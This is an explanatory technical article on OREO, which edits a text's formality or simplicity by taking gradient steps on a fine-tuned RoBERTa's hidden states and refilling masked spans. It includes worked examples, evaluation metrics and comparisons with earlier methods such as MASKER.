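# Steering a masked language model's hidden states to change an attribute of a text

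## Masked language models, hidden states and the task of changing one attribute

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing words from the words on both sides. For each word in a text, it computes hidden states, which are vectors (long lists of numbers) that carry information about grammar, meaning and tone. Steering the model means changing these numbers while it runs, so that its predictions shift toward a chosen attribute of the text, such as formality, simplicity or positive sentiment. The model can then rewrite a casual sentence as a formal one, a few words at a time, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). *Text Revision by On-the-Fly Representation Optimization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced OREO, the most fully developed method of this kind.

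### From words to hidden states

Given the sentence "her dope talk changed my mind", where "dope" is slang for excellent, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which made this approach popular, used a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a retrained version of BERT on which OREO builds, used about 50,000. Rare words break into several pieces, but we assume here that each of the six words is one token. The model also puts a special token in front, whose vector serves as a summary of the whole text for classification.

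Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers (in the base-size models) that encodes which token it is and its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which outputs a new vector for every position. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, written H_t^l for token t at layer l, with layer 0 for the starting vectors. The example has seven positions and thirteen levels, counting layer 0, so it has 91 hidden states, or about 70,000 numbers. These numbers are computed from this particular sentence, while the 110 million weights in BERT's base version are the same for every input.

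Positions exchange information through self-attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "dope", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sentence and divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

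Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Several of these computations run in parallel in each layer, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After a few layers, the vector at "dope" also reflects that the word describes a talk.

In BERT, every position uses information from all the others, on both its left and right. In GPT models, each position uses only what is to its left, which works well for writing a text from beginning to end but less well for editing. To predict the second word of the example, a left-to-right model can use only "her", while a masked model can also use "talk changed my mind".

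### Training on missing words

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in each training text. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because masks do not occur in the texts that users later give the model, so training only on masks would create a mismatch between training and use. Liu and colleagues kept the same objective, but chose new tokens to mask each time a text was used and trained on about 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT.

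The prediction itself comes from an output layer, the language-model head or LM head. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the masked position and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary:

P(x_t | H_t^L) = softmax(W_LMᵀ H_t^L)

Here L is the last layer and W_LM holds the head's weights. For "her ___ talk changed my mind", the head might give high probabilities to "last", "little" or "inspiring". Steering is possible because the hidden state is the formula's only input, so changing the hidden states can change the word probabilities without changing the weights.

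Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still build masked models, mostly to classify and retrieve text. Many use ModernBERT, an updated design that takes in 8,192 tokens at once and comes in versions of about 150 and 350 million parameters (*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, 2026). McCarthy (2026), in *LAMB*, trained a masked model on more than 74 billion tokens of Latin. Training methods have changed slightly, and *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports masking 30% of the text for most of the training and 15% near the end. Left-to-right models are better at writing text, according to a matched comparison that *NeoMME* (2026) cites.

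### Two kinds of gradient

A gradient lists, for each number in a computation, how fast the result would change if that number increased slightly. Training and steering both compute gradients by standard backpropagation, but training uses them to change the model's weights, while steering uses them to change its hidden states.

Suppose a small classifier, the attribute head, takes a hidden state h and outputs the probability p that the text is formal. In the simplest case p = σ(w·h), where w is the classifier's weight vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. There are two ways to raise log p:

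∂ log p / ∂w = (1 − p) h

∂ log p / ∂h = (1 − p) w

A step along the gradient with respect to w changes the classifier. It moves w toward this text's hidden state, so the classifier will score this text and others like it as more formal. This is useful during training, when the text is formal and the classifier hasn't learned that yet. But "her dope talk changed my mind" is informal, so the step would make the classifier less accurate.

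A step along the gradient with respect to h leaves the classifier unchanged and moves the hidden state in the direction w, which the classifier treats as formal. The change applies only to this text. OREO uses both gradients, at different times. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on labelled text to fill masks and classify the attribute. They then froze the weights, and at inference OREO takes small, fixed-size gradient steps on the hidden states.

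A hidden state is a vector, and after it is moved, there may be no sentence that would have produced it. It still has to be turned back into words, which OREO does with the LM head.

### The task and its data

Li and colleagues define the task as taking a text X with attribute z and producing a text X* with the target attribute z*, while keeping all other features as fixed as possible. For example, if z is informal and z* is formal, "her excellent talk changed my mind" would be a good X*.

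The easiest way to learn this would be from parallel data, such as pairs containing an informal and a formal version of the same sentence. But people have to write these pairs, and for most attributes no one has. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the field, describes the non-parallel alternative, which uses one collection of texts for each attribute, with no links between individual sentences. Such collections are often easy to assemble. Malmi, Severyn and Rothe (2020), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models*, give the example of reviews, which can be sorted into positive and negative by their star ratings.

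But labels do not show which words carry the attribute. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) gives the example of two collections of sentences, one by Dickens and one from modern fiction. A person asked to modernise "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success" would write something like "Oliver thought the gathering was successful". A system that has learned only how the two collections differ may well produce "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", because "Oliver" and "York" are as typical of the Dickens collection as "deemed" is. Li and colleagues had easier material. They took sentences from paired corpora and discarded the pairing, so much of their formal and informal text covered the same topics.

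### Three demands that conflict

A good edit has the target attribute, preserves the content of the source and reads fluently. Meeting one or two of these demands is easy. Returning the input unchanged preserves all the content and is as fluent as the source, and replacing every input with the same well-written formal sentence gives perfect formality and fluency. Meeting all three is harder, because each word changed to alter the attribute may lose some meaning or break the grammar. Pang cites two earlier studies in which each pair of the three scores was inversely correlated.

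Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, found that changing the attribute conflicts with preserving the content even within a single system. They retrained several sentiment-transfer models from scratch on Yelp reviews, five times each. Between runs, accuracy on the target sentiment varied by up to 5 percentage points and overlap with the source by up to 8 points, and gains on one tended to come with losses on the other. A small lead on one score is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

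### How researchers score the results

To measure whether the attribute has changed, most researchers train a classifier and report accuracy, the share of outputs that it assigns to the target class. This classifier should be separate from the one used for steering, so that the method isn't evaluated with its own classifier. Li and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa for this purpose, which classified 94% of validation sentences correctly. Since the evaluation classifier and the steering method both start from RoBERTa, they may still make some of the same mistakes.

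For content the usual measure is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, designed in 2002 for machine translation. It counts how many of the output's n-grams (runs of n neighbouring words) also occur in a comparison text. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs there, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU takes these precisions p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words and combines them:

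BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the comparison text and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the comparison text. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

In style transfer the comparison text can be the source or a human rewrite. Compare "her excellent talk changed my mind" with its source. Five of six single words match, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three runs of four. The lengths are equal, so BLEU is (5/6 · 3/5 · 2/4 · 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54, or 54 points. An unchanged copy would get 100. "Her dull talk changed my mind" would get the same 54 as the correct edit, although it reverses the meaning. (Papineni and colleagues meant the score for whole test sets, where such accidents partly average out.)

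Human rewrites are of limited use as references, because text left unchanged can score well against them. When Pang compared the outputs of earlier systems with human rewrites of 1,000 Yelp sentences, the unchanged inputs had a BLEU of 31.4, against 22.5 for the best system, even though their accuracy on the target sentiment was only 2.4%. For formality, *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that learned measures of content mostly agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that a content measure has to allow for the intended change of style. Researchers show little agreement on a replacement, and *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) counted 35 different automatic content measures in 66 papers.

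Simplification researchers prefer SARI, which scores the n-grams that a system added, kept and deleted against human-written simplifications and averages the three scores. Copying the input scores badly on this metric. On the simplification test set of Li and colleagues, the unchanged input scored 67.0 for keeping and zero for adding and deleting, so its SARI was 67.0/3, or 22.3.

Fluency scores usually rest on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token:

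PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | context))

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) names GPT-2 as a typical model for measuring fluency this way. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but Pang points out that a string of very common words can have a low perplexity and still be unnatural.

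To rank systems, researchers often merge attribute accuracy a and BLEU b into one number, either the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b) or the geometric mean √(ab). Both punish a one-sided system. Two older methods that Li and colleagues tested on formality, CrossAlign and MultiDec, show how much the choice of mean matters:

| System | BLEU | Formality accuracy | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
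|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAlign | 4.77 | 75.9 | 40.3 | 8.98 | 19.03 |
| MultiDec | 14.04 | 21.32 | 17.7 | 16.93 | 17.30 |

CrossAlign's outputs are mostly formal but have almost nothing in common with the human rewrites, and the ordinary average hides this. The harmonic mean puts CrossAlign well behind MultiDec, while the geometric mean, which penalizes a low score less, puts it slightly ahead. Pang calls the geometric mean arbitrary because accuracy and content scores have different ranges on different datasets, but papers still use it, including *HyperStyler* (2026). Neither mean in the table has a separate term for fluency, since Li and colleagues use BLEU to measure both content and fluency.

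Merged scores can also be gamed. Tikhonov and colleagues took the outputs that a classifier had marked as having the wrong sentiment and replaced each with a copy of the right-sentiment output from the same batch that overlapped most with the input. Accuracy rose to 100% and BLEU stayed within its normal variation, although many of the outputs were now rewrites of other sentences.

### The editing loop in outline

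OREO edits a text in rounds. The attribute head scores the text, and if the probability of the target attribute is below a threshold δ, the method chooses the span (a short run of neighbouring tokens) that seems to count most against the target attribute. In the example, this would ideally be "dope". A gradient step moves the text's hidden states toward the target attribute. The method then masks the span, and the LM head fills it with new words, guided by the moved hidden states of the surrounding text. The attribute head scores the new text, and the rounds continue until the score reaches δ or the method reaches its maximum number of rounds.

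## How the gradient step moves the hidden states

The direction of OREO's gradient step depends on the design of the attribute head and on what the head learned in training.

### The attribute head

The head is one linear layer followed by a softmax. Its input comes from the special token in front of the text, at position 0 (the summary token, for short). A standard classifier on RoBERTa would use only this token's vector from the last layer. Li and colleagues join its vectors from all layers into one long vector:

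P(Z | X) = softmax(W_Attᵀ [H_0^0, H_0^1, …, H_0^L])

Here Z ranges over the attribute's values, such as formal and informal, and W_Att holds the head's weights. The input has 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers, counting the starting vectors, and each attribute value has its own weight for each number. The first 768 numbers are the same for every text because they encode only the summary token and its position, so only the other 12 vectors carry information about a particular text.

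With two values, the softmax reduces to the σ function of the simple classifier described earlier. Let h be the long vector, and let w be the weights for "formal" minus the weights for "informal". Then

P(formal) = σ(w·h), and log(P / (1 − P)) = w·h

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds. Log-odds of 0 mean both values are equally likely, while 4 and −4 correspond to probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. The log-odds are convenient because they are linear in h, whereas the probability flattens out near 0 and 1.

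Li and colleagues chose this design because a head on the last layer alone did worse in a preliminary experiment, for which they give no figures. They took the idea from Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). Tenney and colleagues found that different layers of BERT hold different kinds of information. They froze BERT and trained small classifiers on its hidden states for eight labelling tasks. Each classifier used a weighted mix of all layers, and the learned weights showed which layers helped most. Parts of speech came from the lowest layers, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Grammatical information was mostly in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across almost the whole network.

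Formality probably involves both kinds. Slang such as "dope" can be recognized from a single word, but recognizing a missing subject requires the structure of the sentence. None of the eight tasks was about style, so the results are only indirect support for using every layer.

Later studies found different results on how much the extra layers help. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared every layer of several models, including BERT, on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, which they think can become too specialised in the model's original training task. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including RoBERTa-base, and their results are less favourable to OREO's design. When a classifier used only the summary token, the best layer was a late one in 67% of runs. A learned mix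 of all layers scored 0.683, slightly below the last layer alone (0.692), although the best single layer reached 0.715.

This result may not apply to OREO. Batra and colleagues tested a mix with one weight per layer, while OREO's head has a separate weight for every number in every layer. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model itself, so each layer could adapt to the head.

### Fine-tuning comes first

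OREO does not change the model's weights while it edits, but the model must be fine-tuned first. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, going through the data twice for formality and six times for simplification. This took a modest amount of computing time, up to 8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, but each new attribute requires its own labelled sentences and another round of fine-tuning.

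Training on both mask filling and attribute classification matters because the attribute head uses only the summary token, while the LM head uses only the last-layer state at the masked position. Raising the formality probability will therefore change the new words only if the network connects the two. Li and colleagues hypothesize that after fine-tuning, the same hidden states can both reveal the attribute and guide the LM head toward words that fit it. In support, they report that the outputs were less formal when they replaced the gradient with noise or left the states unchanged.

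### The loss and the update

To edit a text with hidden states H toward the target attribute z*, OREO computes the loss

ℒ = −log P(z* | H)

The loss is close to zero when the head is almost certain that the text has the target attribute, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.02 gives 3.9. Backpropagation then yields ∇ℒ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states, and OREO moves them to

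H′ = H − λ ∇ℒ / ‖∇ℒ‖

The minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher loss. ‖∇ℒ‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by it leaves a vector of length 1, so the step always has length λ.

Without the division, the step would shrink as the head's probability P rose. If the head acts directly on h, the gradient is −(1 − P)w, which at P = 0.9 is only a tenth as long as w. The division cancels the factor (1 − P), so a text that is already fairly formal gets as long a step as a very informal one. Any smooth loss that falls steadily as P rises, such as the negative log-odds, has a gradient in the same direction, so after the division it gives the same step.

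### Why this direction is the best one

Let d be any change to the hidden states with a length of at most λ, so that H + d lies in a ball of radius λ around H. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

ℒ(H + d) ≈ ℒ(H) + ∇ℒ · d

The first term does not depend on d, so the best d makes the dot product as negative as possible. The dot product equals ‖∇ℒ‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Its lowest possible value is −λ‖∇ℒ‖, which requires the full length λ and a direction exactly opposite to the gradient (cos θ = −1). Only one change meets both conditions:

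d = −λ ∇ℒ / ‖∇ℒ‖

This is OREO's update. The result is a standard one, and the textbook chapter *Gradient Methods* calls this the direction of steepest descent.

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. *Gradient Methods* gives a bound on the error for functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate. If M is the largest such rate, then

ℒ(H′) ≤ ℒ(H) − λ‖∇ℒ‖ + Mλ²/2

The second term on the right is the improvement the expansion predicts, and the third is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The bound guarantees a lower loss only if λ is less than 2‖∇ℒ‖/M. A longer step may still lower the loss, but it may overshoot and raise it. Li and colleagues did not estimate M for their fine-tuned model, so they had to find a suitable λ by experiment.

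Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used the same formula to make the correct label less likely, whereas OREO uses it to make the target label more likely. They moved the word vectors of each training text a fixed distance in the direction that lowered the correct label's probability, then trained the classifier to label the altered texts correctly. This made the classifier more accurate on ordinary texts.

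Miyato and colleagues also explain why such a step differs from adding noise. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it hardly changes the loss. The hidden states of "her dope talk changed my mind" contain roughly 70,000 numbers, so the cosine between a random direction and the gradient would typically be about 0.004 in size, and negative as often as positive. On film reviews, all their classifiers trained with gradient-based changes beat all those trained with random ones.

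Because the gradient is so efficient at changing the attribute head's output, a step can move the head's prediction to the target attribute without improving the text. Research on adversarial examples has found that tiny changes chosen using the gradient can flip a classifier's decision even when a person sees no difference.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that h has only two numbers, that w = (3, 4), and that λ = 1.6. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the direction of the step is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The state moves by

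d = 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28)

and the log-odds rise by

w·d = 3 × 0.96 + 4 × 1.28 = 8

which is λ times the length of w. If the state starts at (−1, −0.25), its log-odds are −4 and the probability of "formal" is 0.018. After the step the state is (−0.04, 1.03), the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.982.

Other steps of the same length would raise the log-odds by less. Adding 1.6 to only the second number would raise them by 6.4, and adding it to only the first would raise them by 4.8. A step in the direction (4, −3), at right angles to w, would leave them unchanged.

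The first-order expansion gives the right direction here but overestimates the improvement. At the starting point, the gradient of the loss has length 0.982 × 5 = 4.91, so the expansion predicts that the loss will fall by 1.6 × 4.91 = 7.86. But the loss starts at only 4.02 and can't go below zero. It actually falls by 4.00, to 0.02.

In this example the best direction is the same for every text, so the step amounts to adding a fixed vector. In OREO the gradient also passes through RoBERTa's layers, where the attention weights differ from text to text, so the direction differs too.

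### Why OREO takes one short step

OREO could instead keep moving the hidden states until the attribute head gave the target attribute a probability close to 1. Li and colleagues decided against this because it "can corrupt or even eliminate other useful features" of the text. Suppose the first number in the example also encodes the speaker's enthusiasm. The step then raises enthusiasm by 0.96, although the aim was only to make the text more formal. A step ten times as long would raise it by 9.6. Only properties that the model encodes at right angles to w stay the same.

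The optimisation also has no natural end point, because with a linear head the probability keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it as h moves along w. Full optimisation would keep moving the hidden states further from any that RoBERTa computes for real sentences, so the method needs a limit on the distance, which λ provides.

Li and colleagues tried four values of λ. In the two-dimensional example, starting from a probability of 0.018, they would have these effects:

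| λ | Change in the state | Rise in log-odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.48, 0.64) | 4 | 0.500 |
| 1.2 | (0.72, 0.96) | 6 | 0.881 |
| 1.6 | (0.96, 1.28) | 8 | 0.982 |
| 2.0 | (1.20, 1.60) | 10 | 0.998 |

Going from 1.6 to 2.0 adds less than two percentage points to the probability but increases every side effect by a quarter. The real trade-off may differ, since these numbers depend on the weights and the starting point.

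Li and colleagues chose a step size of 1.6 after validation on formality and used it for simplification without retuning it. They do not report results for the other three values, so it is unclear how sensitive OREO is to the step size. *Gradient Methods* suggests taking the largest constant step for which the algorithm does not diverge, but that advice is for minimising a function over many steps, whereas OREO needs a step that changes the words while preserving the meaning.

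Whether 1.6 is a small step depends on how long the hidden states are, which Li and colleagues do not report. Miyato and colleagues faced the same issue in their classifiers, so they rescaled the word vectors to a standard mean and variance. Otherwise, the model could have made a fixed-length change insignificant by learning very long vectors. OREO's value of 1.6 may therefore not suit another model, or even RoBERTa after different fine-tuning.

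Li and colleagues also do not say whether ‖∇ℒ‖ is the length of the gradient for all the hidden states together or for each one separately. Read literally, the update formula means the first, so the total change to the example sentence's 91 vectors has a length of 1.6. If OREO normalised each vector's gradient separately, every vector with a nonzero gradient would move by 1.6, and the total change would have a length of about 15.

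OREO has two further safeguards. It computes the hidden states from the complete sentence before masking anything, so they still carry the meaning of the words it is about to remove. It also replaces only one span per round and then computes new hidden states from the edited text, so the shifts do not add up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other attributes may still change along with the target, and suggest that future work could reduce this by training models to separate different properties in their hidden states.

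### Which hidden states move

The attribute head uses only the summary token's vectors, but the gradient step also moves the hidden states of ordinary words. Backpropagation starts at the top of the network and works down. For the token at position t in any layer l below the last, it computes

∂ℒ/∂H_t^l = D_t^l + Σ_s (∂H_s^(l+1)/∂H_t^l)ᵀ ∂ℒ/∂H_s^(l+1)

D_t^l is the direct effect of the state on the attribute head. This effect is zero at every position except the summary token's. The sum covers indirect effects, since each state also influences the states in the next layer. In the last layer, only the direct effect remains.

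The word "dope" shows how this works:

- In layer 12, the last one, "dope" has no gradient, because the attribute head does not use it and no further layer follows. The same is true of the other five words, so the summary token is the only one that moves.
- In layer 11, "dope" has a gradient, because layer 12 uses self-attention to compute the summary token's vector from all the positions in layer 11. The gradient tends to be small if the summary token gives "dope" little attention.
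- In layer 10, there are more routes. "Dope" influences the summary token in layer 11, and it also influences the other words there, which in turn influence the summary token in layer 12.

There are more routes in the lower layers, and they reach the starting vectors in layer 0. In total, 85 of the example's 91 hidden states can receive a gradient. OREO chooses a span by comparing the gradients of the words' starting vectors, which would all be zero if the gradient reached only the head's direct inputs.

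The missing gradients in layer 12 do no harm, because the LM head fills a masked position using only that position's own layer-12 state, which the network computes from layer-11 states. The gradient step does move the summary token's layer-12 vector, which raises the attribute head's probability but can't affect the new words. If λ limits the total change, some of that change is therefore wasted.

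All the influence on the new words must therefore come through layers 0 to 11. At each layer, the masked position draws on the shifted states of the summary token and the surrounding words. OREO's head may help here because it uses all the layers, though Li and colleagues do not mention this possible benefit. The state of "dope" in layer 5, for example, gets a gradient by a short route through the summary token in layer 6, as well as by the longer route through the summary token's vector in layer 12. A head on the last layer alone would leave only routes through that layer 12 vector.

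This account of the gradient's path is based on the published equations and has not been checked against the code Li and colleagues released, which may differ in its details.

The derivation of the best direction also fits OREO only approximately. Backpropagation measures how a small shift in one layer would change the loss if the network recomputed all the higher layers. OREO instead holds the shifted states of the surrounding text fixed when it fills the span. A shift in the layer-5 state of "talk" can influence the masked position in layer 6, but not the layer-6 state of "talk", which has its own shift. The gradient therefore only roughly predicts how the shifts will affect the words OREO writes.

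## How a span is chosen, masked and refilled

OREO can change only the words it masks, so every round depends on picking the right span. It then has to fill the gap with words that suit the target attribute and keep the original meaning.

### Scoring the spans

Li and colleagues score each token by how strongly the loss depends on it. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's starting vector, in layer 0, and compute its length:

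a_t = ‖∂ℒ/∂H_t^0‖

Moving this vector a small distance ε lowers the loss by at most about ε·a_t, by the same first-order approximation as for the gradient step. A large norm therefore suggests that changing the token could bring the text much closer to the target attribute.

Informal wording often runs over several tokens, so OREO scores whole spans of up to four. For N tokens starting at position t, the score is

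a(t, N) = (a_t + a_{t+1} + … + a_{t+N−1}) / (N + c)

Li and colleagues set the constant c to 1. Take their own example, "Your work so dope u should publish it!", and suppose that the norms are 0.1 for "work", 0.6 for "so", 0.9 for "dope", 0.7 for "u" and 0.1 for "should" (invented numbers). The main candidates then have these scores:

| Span | Sum of norms | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
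| dope | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| so dope | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| dope u | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| so dope u | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| work so dope u | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

With c = 1, "so dope u" has the highest score. With c = 0, the score is a plain average, which cannot exceed the largest norm in the span, so "dope" alone would score highest. Setting c to 1 is like averaging in one extra token with a norm of zero, which halves the score of a single token but lowers the score of a four-token span by only a fifth. Adding a neighbour raises the score whenever the neighbour's norm is greater than the span's current score, which is true of "u" and "so" but not of "work". With a very large c, the span with the largest sum of norms would score highest, so OREO would always mask four tokens.

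The norm measures sensitivity and has no sign, so a word that already makes the text more formal can also have a large norm. OREO may then replace that word when it should keep it.

Still, there is good evidence that gradient norms find the words a classifier relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compares several ways of finding such words and, for BERT, recommends the gradient norm over more complex methods when a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. It also warns that a method which works for one model or kind of pattern may fail for another, so the result may hold better for slang than for informal sentence structure.

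Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, masked the tokens with the largest gradient norms and had a second model refill them until a classifier changed its decision. On film reviews, their edits changed 17% of the words, compared with 26% when they picked the tokens at random. On a reading-comprehension task, the gradient-based edits changed the decision in 92% of cases and the random ones in 80%. They wanted to explain classifiers, and some of their edits exposed accidental patterns in the training data. OREO risks selecting words because of such patterns too, because its score points to whatever the attribute head uses, even if that is a word about the topic.

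Li and colleagues guard against one form of this error by removing named entities, such as people and places, from the chosen span. Otherwise OREO might turn "Oliver" and "York" into "Karl" and "LA", as in Pang's example. Users can also pick the span themselves, since choosing a span and refilling it are separate steps. In one test sentence, OREO left an unmatched bracket in place but removed it after a user pointed it out.

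Later work has kept the span score but not the rest of the method. In *LaSEr-Edit*, Son, Eom and colleagues (2024) use OREO's norms but mask every token whose norm is at least the average for the text. If the other four tokens of the example also had norms of 0.1, the average would be 0.31, and this rule would pick the same three tokens. Son and colleagues found that small models trained for a single task located errors about as well as large language models, and much faster.

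### Filling a gap of unknown length

A masked model predicts one token per mask, so an ordinary RoBERTa could replace "so dope u" only with three tokens. Li and colleagues add two special tokens to allow other lengths. LM-MASK marks the positions to fill, and PAD is a blank that the model can predict where it needs no word. OREO adds K extra masks after the span and deletes every PAD from the result, so a span of N tokens can become zero to N + K tokens long. K was 1 in the experiments, so a text could grow by at most one token per round.

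RoBERTa has to learn these tokens during fine-tuning. In each training text, Li and colleagues replace one span with three LM-MASK tokens, and they add PAD to the target if the span is shorter than three tokens. For "Good luck to you!", the input is three masks followed by "to you!", and the target is "Good luck PAD". They also train on ordinary single-token masking. During editing, they replace a span of one to four tokens with one more mask than it has tokens, so the number of masks ranges from two to five and often differs from the three used in training. Li and colleagues do not discuss whether this matters.

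The padding comes from *Felix*, an editing system by Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues (2020). They padded every insertion to eight masks, which was enough for over 99% of the insertions in their training data.

Newer methods are more flexible about the length of the replacement. Son and colleagues have a masked model propose words for a fixed number of masks, then compare replacements of every length up to that number. Choosing a length is a larger problem for masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masks over many steps. In *DreamOn* (2026), the model can predict an "expand" token, which turns into two masks, or a "delete" token, which removes the position. A gap can therefore grow far beyond its original size, up to a set limit. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) instead trains a small probe to estimate the right length from the hidden states of the masks. The model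 then fills gaps of several lengths close to that estimate in parallel and keeps the result with the best score.

### MASKER's comparison of two models

OREO's closest predecessor is MASKER, which uses padded masks both to choose a span and to fill it. Malmi and colleagues fine-tuned one masked model on both collections of text, with a marker before each text to show its style. Depending on the marker, the model acts as a "source model" or a "target model". MASKER edits the span where the predictions of the two differ most.

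For each span of up to four tokens, the target model proposes its best replacement. MASKER then computes

(p_target(new) − p_target(old)) − max(0, p_source(new) − p_source(old))

Here p_target(new) is the probability that the target model gives to the new words in that gap, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Each p is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, including PAD. The first difference is large when the target model gives the old words a low probability and the new words a high one. A random phone number also has a low probability, but so does any replacement for it, so MASKER tends to leave it unchanged. The second difference removes edits that are also more probable under the source model, since these do not change the style.

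Malmi and colleagues illustrate this with the task of merging two sentences: "Marie Curie was born in Poland. She died in the France." The target model has learned from merged sentences and the source model from separate ones. With invented probabilities, the two obvious edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Target model, old → new | Source model, old → new | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ". She" → "and" | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.05 | 0.45 |
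| "the France" → "France" | 0.02 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 |

Correcting the grammar would raise the target model's probability more than merging the sentences would, but it would raise the source model's probability just as much. MASKER therefore merges the sentences and leaves "the France" unchanged. Without the source model, the share of exactly correct outputs on this task fell from 12.65% to 2.14%.

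Unlike OREO's gradient norm, MASKER's score depends on whether a good replacement exists. But computing it takes many runs of the model. The number of runs grows with the length of the text times the maximum span length, and a nine-token sentence needs roughly 36. OREO gets the norms of all tokens from one forward and one backward pass.

MASKER fills the gap using only the remaining words. Li and colleagues ran it on "As a guy - let me say this", and it produced "As a Christian, I will say this". With "guy" removed, almost any kind of person fits the gap. OREO kept the word and produced "As a guy, please let me say this".

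MASKER also predicts each masked token independently. When Malmi and colleagues used eight masks instead of four, the results were grammatical less often, which they attribute to the independent predictions.

### Writing the new words with moved states

OREO differs from MASKER on both points. It writes the new words one after another, and it uses hidden states that the network computed while the old words were still in the text. Let M = N + K be the number of masks, y_1 to y_M the new tokens, and H′_ctx the moved hidden states of all positions outside the gap. The probability of a replacement is

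P(y_1, …, y_M | H′_ctx) = ∏ P_LM(y_n | H′_ctx, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

where the product runs from n = 1 to M. To predict the first token, the network computes new vectors for the masked positions, layer by layer. For the surrounding words, it uses the stored, moved vectors. OREO then writes the LM head's most probable token at the first mask. The network then recomputes the vectors inside the gap with this token in place, and the LM head predicts the next one.

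The surrounding states, H′_ctx, stay fixed throughout, because recomputing them from the masked text would erase both the gradient step and the traces of the old words.

Writing the tokens in order helps them fit together. *TIGS* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that says Amy often goes to snack bars and leaves two blanks for what she likes eating. "Ice cream" and "fried chips" both fit, but filling the blanks separately can produce "ice chips". OREO avoids this because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. Choosing the most probable token at every step can still miss the most probable replacement as a whole, since the most probable first token may have only improbable continuations.

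### One complete round

Li and colleagues show one round on "Your work so dope u should publish it!", using two extra masks instead of one. The words below come from their example, but the probabilities are invented.

1. The attribute head gives the sentence a formality probability of 0.04, which is below the threshold. Backpropagation yields the norm of every token, and "so dope u" gets the highest span score.
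2. OREO inserts two masks between "u" and "should". The network processes this longer text, with "so dope u" still in it, and computes new hidden states and a new gradient. Adding the masks at this stage means that "should" and the words after it already have their final positions when OREO stores their states.
3. The gradient step moves the hidden states toward "formal".
4. OREO replaces "so", "dope" and "u" with masks, which makes five masks in a row. It keeps the moved states of the other words and of the summary token.
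5. The LM head predicts "is" (0.5), "novel" (0.3), a full stop (0.6), "You" (0.9) and PAD (0.9). The whole replacement has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07.
6. OREO deletes the PAD, which leaves "Your work is novel. You should publish it!" The attribute head scores this text from newly computed states, without any shift. If the probability is now 0.9, the editing stops.

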